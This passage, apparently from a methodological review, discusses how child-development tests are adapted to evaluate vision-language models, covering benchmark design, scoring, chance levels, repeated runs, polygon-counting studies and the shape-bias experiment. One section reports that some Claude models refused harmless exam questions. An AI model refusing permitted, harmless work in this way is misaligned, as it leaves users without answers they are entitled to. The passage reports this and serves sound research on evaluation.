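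Wang and colleagues rebuilt all of the Toolbox's vision-related tests in this way, which gave them ten tasks with hundreds or thousands of items each. They wanted to change as little as possible, but some of the changes were large.

| Task | What the child does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Picture vocabulary | Hears a word and touches one of four drawings | Reads the word and picks one of four photographs by letter |
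| Visual delayed response | Watches a creature go behind one of two walls, waits briefly, then taps a wall | Sees frames from a video and says where an object left the view |
| Delayed memory | Learns a set of animals, waits six to eight minutes, then picks the new animal in each pair | Sees five objects, then picks the new object in each pair, with no delay |
| Subitizing (recognising a small number at a glance) | Sees one to four dots for one second and says how many | Sees one to four objects in a picture that comes between two blank ones |

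Adapting the memory task for a model removes most of its demand on memory. A toddler has to remember the animals for several minutes, but the model still has the earlier pictures in its input and can compare the new ones with them directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their version tests only this kind of retrieval. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 99.9% on it, but that is not evidence that it could remember anything over a delay.

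Timing is also a problem in the subitizing task. The original shows the dots too briefly for a child to count them. The rebuilt version places blank pictures before and after the picture of the objects. These do not limit how long a model has access to the objects, because the middle picture stays in its input while it works out an answer. The rebuilt task may therefore no longer distinguish recognising a number at a glance from counting.

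In the delayed response task, the child has to remember where a creature is hidden. Such scenes are rare in real video, so the researchers looked for clips in which an object left the picture, often because the infant wearing the camera had turned away. The model has to say which edge the object crossed. With eight possible answers, adults were right 63.6% of the time and GPT-5 was right 62.9% of the time. With two, adults scored 98.2% and GPT-5 95.1%. The near-tie on the eight-answer version may mostly reflect ambiguous clips.

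Across the main tasks, adults averaged 93.0%, GPT-5 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.5%, GPT-4o 74.6% and the baby model 63.9%, while guessing would give 31.8%. The baby model had practised these tasks, so its score needs some caution. It did little better than guessing on two other tasks that the researchers had left out of its training, though both closely resembled ones it had practised.

Other researchers write new items on childhood themes. *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Liu, Wu and colleagues, presents ChildBench, a set of 5,346 questions about 4,890 images. The researchers took ideas from early-education websites, made 86 templates in Canva, and filled them with pictures of animals, fruit and similar things. They used few of the websites' own images because many of the worksheets there ask children to circle or colour things. The ten tasks include finding the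 odd one out, counting objects, following tangled lines, and predicting what a folded and cut sheet of paper will look like when opened.

On a random sample of 500 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.6% correctly and GPT-4o 37.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, reached 52.0% on the test set after training on ChildBench examples, and the larger InternVL3.0-38B reached 63.5%. Liu and colleagues compare these results with a score of 96% for five-year-olds.

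Several benchmarks from 2026 follow a similar approach:

- Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, started from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, and collected 388 questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% and adults 94.1%.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KidVis*, used ten kinds of visual task that depend little on knowing what the pictures mean. Children averaged 95.32 and GPT-5 67.33.
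- Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?*, based twelve tasks in a grid world on the Wechsler scales, a long-established set of intelligence tests.

BabyVision also has a version in which image generators answer by drawing a line or a circle on the picture. People usually solve a maze by tracing the path, and a model could see the path but lose track of it when putting it into words. Chen and colleagues report that the generators showed promising results on some tasks that were hard for models answering in words, especially following lines and spotting small differences, but were still unreliable.

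New items are plentiful, and models are less likely to have seen them, but these items lack the kind of research that supports the drawbridge experiment or the hidden-toy task. A worksheet about tangled lines has no control condition, no results by age, and no decades of debate about what a wrong answer means. ChildBench and BabyVision are good evidence that models from 2025 failed at puzzles people find easy, but much weaker evidence about which early ability those models lacked.

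### Checks before collecting data

The easiest way to find out what a question's wording gives away is to remove the part that should matter. If a model can still answer without the picture, or without the sentence that describes the key event, the question contains a clue. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, without seeing the images. For BabyVision, they removed pictures that relied on text or cultural knowledge, and two experts had to agree that each answer came largely from looking at the picture. These checks are sensible, but experts can miss clues that a model picks up, so the checks don't replace a trial without the picture.

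Next, the tester should check whether the model can read the material. Before a puzzle with shapes in a grid, the tester can ask the model to list the shape in each cell. The way images are supplied can also change the scores. When Liu and colleagues took ChildBench questions that come with several separate images and merged each set into one image, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on these questions rose from 19.4% to 53.7%, while their trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 43.5% to 22.8%, reversing which model did better.

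The instructions need testing too. In one *BabyVLM-V2* task, the model must choose the picture that matches an example rather than its mirror image. *BabyVLM-V2* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash got 55 out of 100 right with the standard prompt and 82 when the prompt included one solved example. Two rewordings without an example made almost no difference. A model that improves this much after one example may not have understood the task without it, and infants get practice trials for much the same reason.

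Finally, people have to try the adapted version. Eleven adults took the *BabyVLM-V2* tasks, and their results showed problems with some of them. For example, the adults scored only 87.3% at saying which quarter of a picture contained an object, and a follow-up suggested they would do better if told to take more time. The researchers had not yet tested children, and expected a large study to take a couple of years. ChildBench's figure of 96% comes from two five-year-olds who answered 100 questions with their parents present. A question counted as correct only if both children got it right, which is strict, but two children are too few to show what is typical at five.

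*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares vision-language models with children on cognitive tasks. Testers who adapt a task themselves also need to try the new version on children of several ages, because testing adults can show only that the new items have clear answers. If three-year-olds fail the original task and four-year-olds pass it, the results should be similar on the adapted version. If both ages pass the adapted version easily, the conversion has probably removed what made the task hard for three-year-olds.

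## Getting an answer from a model and scoring it

To test a model, the tester has to get an answer from it and decide whether the answer is right. This is usually simple with a child, who points to a picture or hands over a toy. A language model may write three paragraphs, and may answer differently the next time it gets the same question. How the tester handles this can change the score a great deal, even with the same model and questions.

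### Asking, or comparing probabilities

Most testers send the question as a prompt, let the model write a reply, and have a person or a program find the answer in it. This works with any model, and it is also how people use models in practice.

The other method uses the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible next token. The tester writes the candidate answers in advance and doesn't let the model write anything. For each candidate, the tester gives the model the question followed by that answer, reads off the probability of each token in the answer, and multiplies these together. The candidate with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. (Programs usually add logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the same ranking.)

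Suppose a story ends "Sally will look for her marble in the", and a model gives "basket" a probability of 6% and "box" 2%. The model passes because it gives the right container a higher probability than the wrong one, although it would probably write some other word if it continued the story freely. A tester who read only its replies could miss this difference.

Scoring by total probability puts longer answers at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.2, and each token of a three-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the short answer scores higher, at 0.2 to 0.125. Averaging per token reverses the result. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used totals for one set of reasoning problems and averages for another, in which the answers could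 differ in length. Averages can inflate the score of a long answer, because some of its tokens may be easy to predict from the ones before. Dhole used totals for *BABYREASONINGBENCH* but tried to keep the options about equally long, which avoids most of the problem.

Testers can't compare probabilities in every model. Hu and Frank had to leave out closed models because they needed the probabilities of individual tokens. The method is also poorly suited to the many current models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, because the tester reads the probabilities straight after the question, before the model has written any reasoning.

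### Weaker models and task demands

Hu and Frank asked whether the choice of method affects all models equally. It doesn't affect all children equally. Infants of six to nine months will look towards an object when they hear its name but can't yet say the name, so a test that requires speech hides what they know. An older child would pass both tests. If models are similar, the gap between scores on a demanding test and a less demanding one should be widest for the weakest models.

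They compared two versions of a test for each of four abilities.

| Ability | Problem | More demanding version | Less demanding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Continue a pattern in a grid of digits | The model writes the digits | Testers compare the probabilities of set answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | The model writes the price | Testers compare the probabilities of the right answer ($1.50) and the tempting one ($3) |
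| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Testers measure the word's probability after a prompt that asks what comes next | Testers measure its probability directly after the passage |
| Grammar | Choose between "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence with "chairs" | The prompt asks which sentence is more correct | Testers compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

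A less demanding test requires fewer abilities besides the one it is meant to measure. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into a story adds a task demand, because the model also has to understand the story. Larger numbers make the test harder too, but they add no task demand, because the difficulty is still in the arithmetic.

In March 2024, Hu and Frank ran 13 open models from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral). The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and none had been further trained to follow instructions. The less demanding versions of the tests generally gave better results, but their advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for every ability except reflective reasoning, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. The Pythia models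 mostly didn't follow the trend, which Hu and Frank speculate is because these models were trained on much less text.

The same thing happened as a single model learned. Hu and Frank gave the analogy and word-prediction tests to ten saved versions of OLMo 7B from different points in its training. On both tests, the model showed the ability earlier in training when the format was less demanding. A researcher who used only the harder format would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did, much as Piaget seems to have done with hidden toys.

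Guessing is a problem for part of the evidence, though not for the comparison with children. A model that knows nothing about digit patterns will almost never write the right digits, but it will sometimes pick them from a list by luck. A very good model will do well in both formats. The gap between writing and choosing would therefore shrink as models improved even if task demands had no effect. Hu and Frank's measure, the difference in log odds between the two formats, doesn't correct for this.

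The grammar and word-prediction tests avoid this problem. Guessing gives 50% in both versions of the grammar test, and the word-prediction test compares probabilities without scoring anything as right or wrong. The grammar result only just reached significance (p = 0.046), so the best evidence for the claim comes from word prediction (p = 0.005), which is also the task closest to what the models learned to do in training.

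Choosing from a list can be more demanding than writing an answer. Hu and Frank cite a study in which models did better when they wrote the answer, and suggest that its designers had made the wrong options unusually tempting. How demanding a question is depends on the options as well as the format.

This matters most when researchers compare models of different sizes. If a 1-billion-parameter model fails a written test and a 70-billion-parameter model passes, the larger one may have an ability that the smaller one lacks, or it may only be better at following the question. Giving both models a less demanding version of the test would help show which explanation is right. Researchers can also add a demand deliberately. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) gives models arithmetic problems along with a test of sentence comprehension.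 It leaves out types of sentence on which a model scored below 80% without the arithmetic, because a drop in performance means little if the model already scored poorly.

### Option order and chance level

When a prompt lists the options, a model may favour the first one regardless of the question. Hu and Frank therefore asked each grammar question twice, with the sentences in both orders, and averaged the results. A model that always answers "1" then gets exactly 50%, the same as guessing. A stricter rule gives credit only when the model is right in both orders, which reduces the score for always answering "1" to zero and the score for random guessing to 25%. With more options, shuffling them is usually enough. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) has models rate 20 candidates at a time, in random order so that position provides no clues.

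Interpreting a forced-choice score requires knowing the number of options, because that number determines the chance level. If we assume that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses evenly, we can estimate how often it knows by subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing by one minus the chance level. A score of 60% then corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers with two options, and about 47% with four. The assumption is crude, because a test-taker may rule out some options and guess among the rest.

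Open questions can have a chance level too. If every picture contains one to four objects, a model that has learned this will guess the number correctly a quarter of the time without using the picture.

### Eleven questions per task

Dhole's benchmark, which appeared in January 2026, shows how little a short test can settle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote one question and ten variants of it for each of the 19 tasks, making 209 questions in total, which Dhole checked and lightly edited. Dhole gave them to two small models built like GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One was trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million, including speech addressed to children. They averaged 52% and 54% correct, or 109 and 112 questions, a difference of three questions for ten times as much training text.

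Dhole also draws conclusions from the separate tasks, but these are much less secure. On several tasks, a model got 7 of the 11 questions right, or 64%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 35% to 85%, so the model might fail about two-thirds of such questions or be quite good at them.

Several of the reported gains are tiny when counted in questions. For example, the improvement Dhole lists from 63.64% to 72.73% on the "blicket" task (working out which objects set off a machine) is a change from seven right answers to eight.

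The biggest difference was on a task about working out what causes what, where the model with less training text got nine of the 11 questions right and the other got two. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up in about one comparison in 110. But there are 19 tasks, so the chance of seeing at least one such gap is about 16%. This figure is too low, because the calculation treats the 11 questions as independent when they are variants of one problem.

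The paper doesn't give the number of options per question or the chance level. Dhole describes both models as "clearly above floor" on explicit false-belief tasks, where their scores ranged from 4 to 9 out of 11. With four options, a model that guessed would get seven or more right less than 1% of the time, so some of these scores would be good evidence that the models weren't guessing. With two options, it would get that many right more than a quarter of the time. Similarly, an average total of 52% is about double the chance level with four options but no better than guessing with two.

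More questions would help, but a tester needs about 350 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 70% accuracy. Dhole would have needed more than 6,000 questions to do this for every task, and they would have had to be less alike.

Dhole notes that most of the tasks are trivial for frontier models when written as text, and recommends the benchmark mainly for small models trained on the kind of language children hear. A leading model's perfect score might partly come from training on text about tasks like Sally and Anne's, and the benchmark couldn't rank two models that both had perfect scores.

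### Repeated runs

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can give different answers. Testers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most probable token. This makes results easier to repeat, but it can hide how close the choice between answers was, because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% will look the same as one that gives it 99%.

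The alternative is to keep the randomness and run every prompt several times. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026. The exam has 544 prompts that are meant to be easy for people, and a little over half include an image. For example, models have to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

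The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout but keep the same kind of problem. The models had no tools such as web search or code execution, and each answered every prompt six times.

The main score, which the paper calls family pass^4, is the estimated probability that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four prompts four times. Kelly and colleagues estimate it from six runs of each prompt. For each prompt, they work out the chance that four runs picked at random from the six would all be right. This is 1 if all six were right, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were, and 0 otherwise. They multiply these chances for the four prompts together, then average the products over all the families.

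The rule penalizes a single wrong answer heavily. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right (96%), three prompts have a value of 1 and the fourth has a value of 1/3, so the family score is 33%.

| Model, at its highest tested reasoning setting | Right on a single attempt | Right on all four attempts at a prompt | Right on all 16 attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
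| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. Small differences on single attempts also became large ones on the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the family score.

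Some of this drop is just arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the 16th power). The top five did much better than that. If a model instead gets each prompt either always right or always wrong, 16 attempts give it only four separate chances to fail, and the expected score is 89% (0.97 to the fourth power). The actual average of 85.8% is close to this. The best models mostly got the same few prompts wrong repeatedly rather than making random errors. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent in this way, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much more erratic.

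If a strong model nearly always repeats its answer, a tenth run of the same prompt adds almost no information, and a new prompt adds much more. Repeated runs are still useful for weaker models, and testers need a few to find out whether a model's answers vary. But even a hundred runs of one false-belief story would measure only how stable the model's answer to that story is.

### Does a missed variant mean a missing ability?

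Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability. Part of their evidence is that nearly every model got at least one right answer in nearly every family. A model could meet this very low standard by solving one prompt and failing the other three every time.

Their second reason is better. Failing one prompt in a family only slightly raised a model's chance of failing the others, whereas a model that couldn't count overlapping objects, for instance, should fail most of the prompts about counting them. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, and it would have been 77.4% if its failures on the four prompts had been unrelated. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had only one failed prompt.

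However, different models tended to fail the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got it wrong in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts together produced 11 wrong answers. That variant must be harder for models, even though the reviewers judged it equivalent to the rest. It may involve a task demand that the designers didn't notice, or need an ability that the other three don't. The paper calls this unreliability, which describes the result correctly but doesn't explain it.

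A psychologist would make new versions that changed one feature at a time to find out what was different about the failed variant. The exam's families are a good starting point because they show which prompts to investigate.

### What counts as wrong

Scoring a written reply starts with finding the answer in it. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) uses a typical rule. A program first looks for a boxed answer, a common way to mark the result of a maths problem. If there is no box, it takes the last option, number or line, depending on the task. Rules like this are quick and consistent, but they can pick out the wrong answer. If a model correctly writes "There are four mugs, not 5", a program that takes the last number would record 5.

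Kelly and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge whether each reply was equivalent to the reference answer, so "ten" could count as 10 and 180 minutes as three hours. To check the grading, they had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only about 3% as possibly right. This suggests that the grader wasn't too harsh, but the review didn't cover accepted answers, so it can't show whether the grader was too lenient.

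Some replies contain no answer because the model refuses or runs out of space while it is still reasoning. Across all 18 models, 95% of the failures were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% ran out of space. Only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of runs, and its family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if every refusal counted as right. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because a model shouldn't refuse harmless questions. That makes sense for someone who needs a dependable product, but when studying whether a model can count, it is best to report refusals separately, since a refusal is more like an infant starting to cry halfway through a test.

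A model's answer may also differ from its reasoning. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which models made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, nearly all from the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one. A scorer who checks only final answers will treat these models the same as ones that could not solve the problem at all.

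About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many were near misses, and more than half of the counting errors were off by one or had a single wrong element. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge agreed with it in 84% of cases. The percentages combine all 18 models, and the two weakest produced about a third of the wrong answers. The percentages are therefore at best a rough guide to what the strongest models get wrong.

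More reasoning didn't help much with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Across the 18 models, extra effort raised the family score for counting objects by an average of 1.9 points. A model that has misread a picture usually can't correct the mistake by reasoning for longer. For text tasks, a score means little unless the tester also reports the reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall family score was 74.3% at low effort and 92.4% at the highest.

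### How the questions got into the exam

Kelly and colleagues started from social media posts rather than research on children. They collected posts in which people shared elementary mistakes made by new models, sorted them into types, and wrote new prompts of each type. A prompt had to be easy to explain and solvable without expert knowledge, and it had to look absurd when a leading model got it wrong. The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four runs. They applied a similar rule to the variants.

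For this reason, the scores don't estimate how well models do at basic tasks in general. Suppose the five models had found 95 out of every 100 simple prompts easy, and only the other five went into the exam. A later model that solved 90% of the exam might solve more than 99% of the original hundred. The scores can also overstate a model's ability, because 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, and the exam probably misses any new weaknesses those models have.

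Four people tried each original prompt using only pen and paper, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them solved its original. On the prompts they kept, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the top models' single-attempt scores. The researchers attribute all of these errors to carelessness and none to the prompts. People didn't answer the variants, or answer the same prompt four times, so there is no human family score to compare with the models' scores. If people's errors were independent and they did equally well on the variants, they would get all four prompts in a family right on the first try about 68% of the time.

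Checking the answers removed more prompts than checking the difficulty. Of the 251 families that people found easy enough, the researchers discarded 115 because of problems such as ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, or variants that had changed the task. Testers who adapt a child's task with a few dozen new pictures can expect similar faults, and if they don't look for them, they will count some of their own mistakes as the model's errors.

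## Testing shape

Tests of shape measure at least three abilities. One is naming a familiar shape, such as the octagon of a stop sign. Another is analysing an unfamiliar figure, for instance by counting its sides. A third, which young children also need, is deciding whether a new word refers to things of the same shape, colour or material. A model can do well at one and badly at the others, so a claim that models are "blind" to shape means little until we know which ability the researchers tested.

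### Naming polygons and counting their sides

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025), in *Forgotten Polygons*, tested 13 vision-language models on 2,000 generated pictures of triangles, squares, pentagons, hexagons, heptagons (seven sides) and octagons in different colours, sizes and rotations. For each picture, they asked each model what the shape was and, separately, how many sides it had.

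Nearly every model did well with triangles and squares, but the models did worse with the other shapes. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of pictures a model named correctly and the second is the percentage whose sides it counted correctly.

| Model | Pentagon | Hexagon | Heptagon | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 / 100 | 68 / 78 | 92 / 58 | 49 / 71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87 / 85 | 100 / 95 | 0.1 / 10 | 69 / 78 |
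| Janus-Pro | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0.6 / 4 | 65 / 77 |
| Molmo | 47 / 7 | 93 / 94 | 55 / 51 | 87 / 94 |
| LLaVA-Next | 0 / 0 | 94 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 26 / 99 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 90 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 |

GPT-4o averaged 84% at naming the six shapes and scored under 50% only on octagons, although the paper's abstract says top models score under 50% at identifying regular polygons.

GPT-4o gave the right name for 92% of the heptagons but the right number of sides for only 58%, so it can't have been naming them by counting. It also didn't always use the name to work out the number of sides. All 13 models answered perfectly when asked in text how many sides a named polygon has, so GPT-4o would have been right about 92% of the time if it had named each heptagon and then recalled that heptagons have seven sides.

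Most of the errors seem to come from misidentifying the shapes rather than from arithmetic. When models had to add up the sides of two shapes in a picture, GPT-4o named the shapes correctly in 73% of the pictures. It almost always gave the right number of sides for the shapes it had named, and it added those numbers correctly 98% of the time.

Rudman and colleagues also looked at the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. In LLaVA-OneVision, 99% of the pictures most similar to a triangle, as measured by these numbers, were other triangles. For heptagons, only 41% were other heptagons, and most of the rest were hexagons or octagons. The language part of the model may therefore receive a poor description of heptagons. But the comparison measures overall similarity, so the encoder's output could still contain the number of sides without this having much effect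 on which pictures count as similar.

### A model that always gives the same answer

LLaVA-Next counted the sides of 99% of the octagons correctly but got none of the pentagons, hexagons or heptagons right. This is what we would expect if it answered "8" for any shape with more than four sides. LLaVA-1.5 seems to have done the same with "6".

A model that answers "5" to every picture scores 100% on pentagons and 0% on everything else. A tester who used only pentagons would think it could count sides perfectly. If six kinds of shape are equally common, its overall score is 1/6, or 17%, which is low enough to expose the problem. But a model that counts the sides of triangles and squares correctly and answers "5" for the other four kinds would score 50%, which could be mistaken for moderate ability. It therefore helps to report how often each answer is right when the model gives it. The second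 model's "5" would be right only a quarter of the time.

Rudman and colleagues looked for figures that models could not have memorised. They joined two regular polygons along a side and asked how many sides the result had. A triangle on top of a square looks like a child's drawing of a house. The triangle has three sides and the square has four, but the side they share is no longer part of the outline, so we subtract it once for each shape: 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. (A model that always answers "5" would be right about this figure too.)

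GPT-4o scored 60% on triangles joined to squares, hexagons or octagons, but 0% on triangles joined to pentagons or heptagons and on squares joined to pentagons. Most of the open models got nearly all the joined shapes wrong. Almost all the scores are multiples of 10%, so there were probably only about ten pictures of each kind.

Rudman and colleagues think most of the open models guessed the same number for every figure and were occasionally right by luck. This can't fully explain the results of LLaVA-OneVision, which got every triangle-and-hexagon figure right and every square-and-pentagon figure wrong, even though the subtraction rule gives seven sides for both.

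The rule also fails for a regular triangle on a regular hexagon. Where they meet, the triangle's 60-degree corner and the hexagon's 120-degree corner add up to 180 degrees. Two sides of the triangle therefore line up with sides of the hexagon, and the outline has five sides rather than the seven the rule gives. If the answer key followed the rule, a model that counted correctly was marked wrong.

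### Familiar shapes and labelled sides

GPT-4o counted the sides of arrows, stars and plus signs correctly 84% to 89% of the time. When Rudman and colleagues put an arrow on top of a plus sign, every model scored 0%. They conclude that the models recall how many sides familiar shapes have instead of counting them.

Models also got almost no irregular polygons with four to eight sides right, which makes it less likely that they failed on the combined figure just because it has more sides. Most of their correct answers on irregular polygons were for triangles. The overall scores for irregular polygons are harder to use because the paper's text gives 42% as the highest, while its table lists 60% for Molmo and 100% for another model, G-LLaVA.

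*CounterCount* (2026) objects that tests with geometric shapes make it hard to separate errors caused by prior knowledge from limits of perception. An unfamiliar polygon may be harder both to see clearly and to remember. One way to separate the two is to vary how much the model already knows. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) asks for the shape of a traffic sign, a plain coloured object, and a "target" with no familiar associations. A model that recognises a stop sign can answer "octagon" without examining its edges, but it can't do this with the target.

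Rudman and colleagues also tried to help the models by labelling each side of a heptagon. They compared a direct question with a prompt that told the model to reason step by step using the labels. When the labels were random letters, GPT-4o's score was 7% with the direct question and 93% with the longer prompt. (The abstract attributes this result to irregular polygons, but it comes from regular heptagons.)

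Random letters are a useful control because if the labels run from 1 to 7, a model can read off the highest number instead of counting. Letters in random order don't reveal the answer, but the model can still count letters instead of sides. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o also got 96% on the arrow and plus sign, which had 15 labelled sides. It could evidently list and count 15 marked items, so with the plain figure it probably had trouble picking out the sides. The other four models in this comparison scored between 0% and 25% on the same labelled figure.

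Qwen2-VL's score on unlabelled heptagons rose from 0% to 99% when the researchers added an ordinary step-by-step prompt, but there is reason to doubt that the model had started counting sides. The same kind of prompt left it at 0% on the arrow and plus sign. Models that couldn't count a heptagon's sides usually answered six or eight. Every picture in that condition was a heptagon, so the score would also have jumped if the prompt had only changed Qwen2-VL's usual guess to seven. Testing the prompt on hexagons and octagons would show whether the model was counting.

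### Newer models and harder figures

Newer models do much better at recognising simple shapes. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (October 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on scenes containing several shapes. The model counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5% of scenes. When shown one shape cut out of a scene, it could tell whether the shape belonged to a named class, such as parallelograms, 95.9% of the time. But when it had to count only the shapes in a named class, it was right in 72.0% of scenes.

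The paper concludes that most of the counting errors don't come from missing or misreading individual shapes. Whether that holds depends on how many shapes each scene contains. If a scene has eight, and the model classifies each one correctly 95.9% of the time with independent errors, it will get all eight right in only 72% of scenes (0.959 to the eighth power). Small errors in recognising shapes could then account for the whole drop. They could not if scenes had only two or three shapes, and the paper's conclusion would be much better supported.

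Models sometimes do better than people at analysing figures. In *SPHINX* (2025), GPT-5 was right 76% of the time when it had to count all the smaller shapes inside a larger one, while people were right 55.2% of the time. The people had to keep track of the shapes in their heads, whereas GPT-5 could write out a list. When GPT-5 failed, it had often misread the picture, for example by seeing five rows of shapes instead of four, but reasoned correctly from there.

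Unfamiliar solids were still difficult for leading models in August 2026. *PolyComp* (2026) uses solids built from cubes and tests whether a model can pick the component that fits a target solid. The best scores were 53.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 42.5% for a Claude model and 28.3% for a Gemini model, compared with 25% for guessing.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 81.0% of the problems about splitting a block but only 34.4% of those about rectangular loops. In the block problems, some wrong components stick out too far or leave a corner missing. *PolyComp* suggests that these flaws may make the wrong components easier to rule out, in which case a model could use a shortcut without working out how the whole solid fits together.

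Drawn answers have their own task demands. *Groundbench* (2026) has models trace an object in a picture by writing the coordinates of points along its edge. Leading models approach 90% accuracy when they only have to put a box around the object, but a box reveals almost nothing about the object's shape. A poor outline could mean that the model doesn't see the edge accurately, or that it fails to choose the set number of points and write them all down correctly. LEVANTE-bench and BabyVision include other demanding tests of shape, such as mental rotation and following contours.

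### The dax experiment

Questions about names and sides have right answers. The best-known developmental task about shape doesn't. A child who hears someone call a blue wooden toy a "dax" can't tell from one example whether the word means things of that shape, blue things or wooden things. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested which of these children assume. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes a session with a three-year-old:

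1. The experimenter puts a blue, wooden, U-shaped toy about two inches wide on the table and says, "This is a dax."
2. The experimenter brings out seven other toys. Some have the same shape but are larger or smaller, some are made of cloth or sponge, and some have a different shape.
3. The experimenter holds up one toy at a time and asks, "Is this a dax?"
4. Sometimes the experimenter holds up two toys together and asks which of them is a dax.

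The original dax stayed in view, so the child didn't have to remember it. The name and the object were both new, which ruled out earlier experience with either. Two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults tended to extend the name to toys of the same shape, even when the size or material differed. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias.

The experiment also had a version without names, in which people said which objects were alike. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues explain in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* that the researchers expected children to choose less systematically in this version. If children grouped objects by shape even without names, the experiment would not show anything specific to word learning.

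Psychologists still disagree about how to explain the shape bias. Children may have learned that names for objects usually go with shapes, or they may believe more generally that shape shows what kind of thing an object is. *How Specific is the Shape Bias?* found that three-year-olds chose by shape both when they extended a new name and when they looked for an object of the same kind. This favours the second explanation, because looking for an object of the same kind didn't involve a new name.

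Learning contributes to the shape bias. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes a study in which 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for groups of objects that shared a shape. They then extended other new names by shape. Kucker and colleagues report that the number of words a child can say predicts the bias better than the child's age does.

Small details of the test also affect the results. When three-year-olds and other young children hear names for soft, deformable things, they extend them mainly by shape if they have to choose between two objects. If they answer yes or no about one object at a time, they can accept both, and they extend the names by shape or material. A warm-up with a rubber duck encourages choices by shape, and one with modelling dough encourages choices by material. At 16 months, children who sat in a highchair, where they usually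 encounter soft food, paid more attention to material than children at an ordinary table.

Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) also adapted the task for a dog in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*. They tested Gable, a border collie who correctly fetched 43 of 54 toys by name. They made the dax larger and avoided sponge so that he wouldn't choke, and covered every toy in the same layers of cloth so that smell would give no clues. Gable chose a toy of the dax's size over a larger one in all ten trials that offered both, but he showed no preference for the dax's shape.

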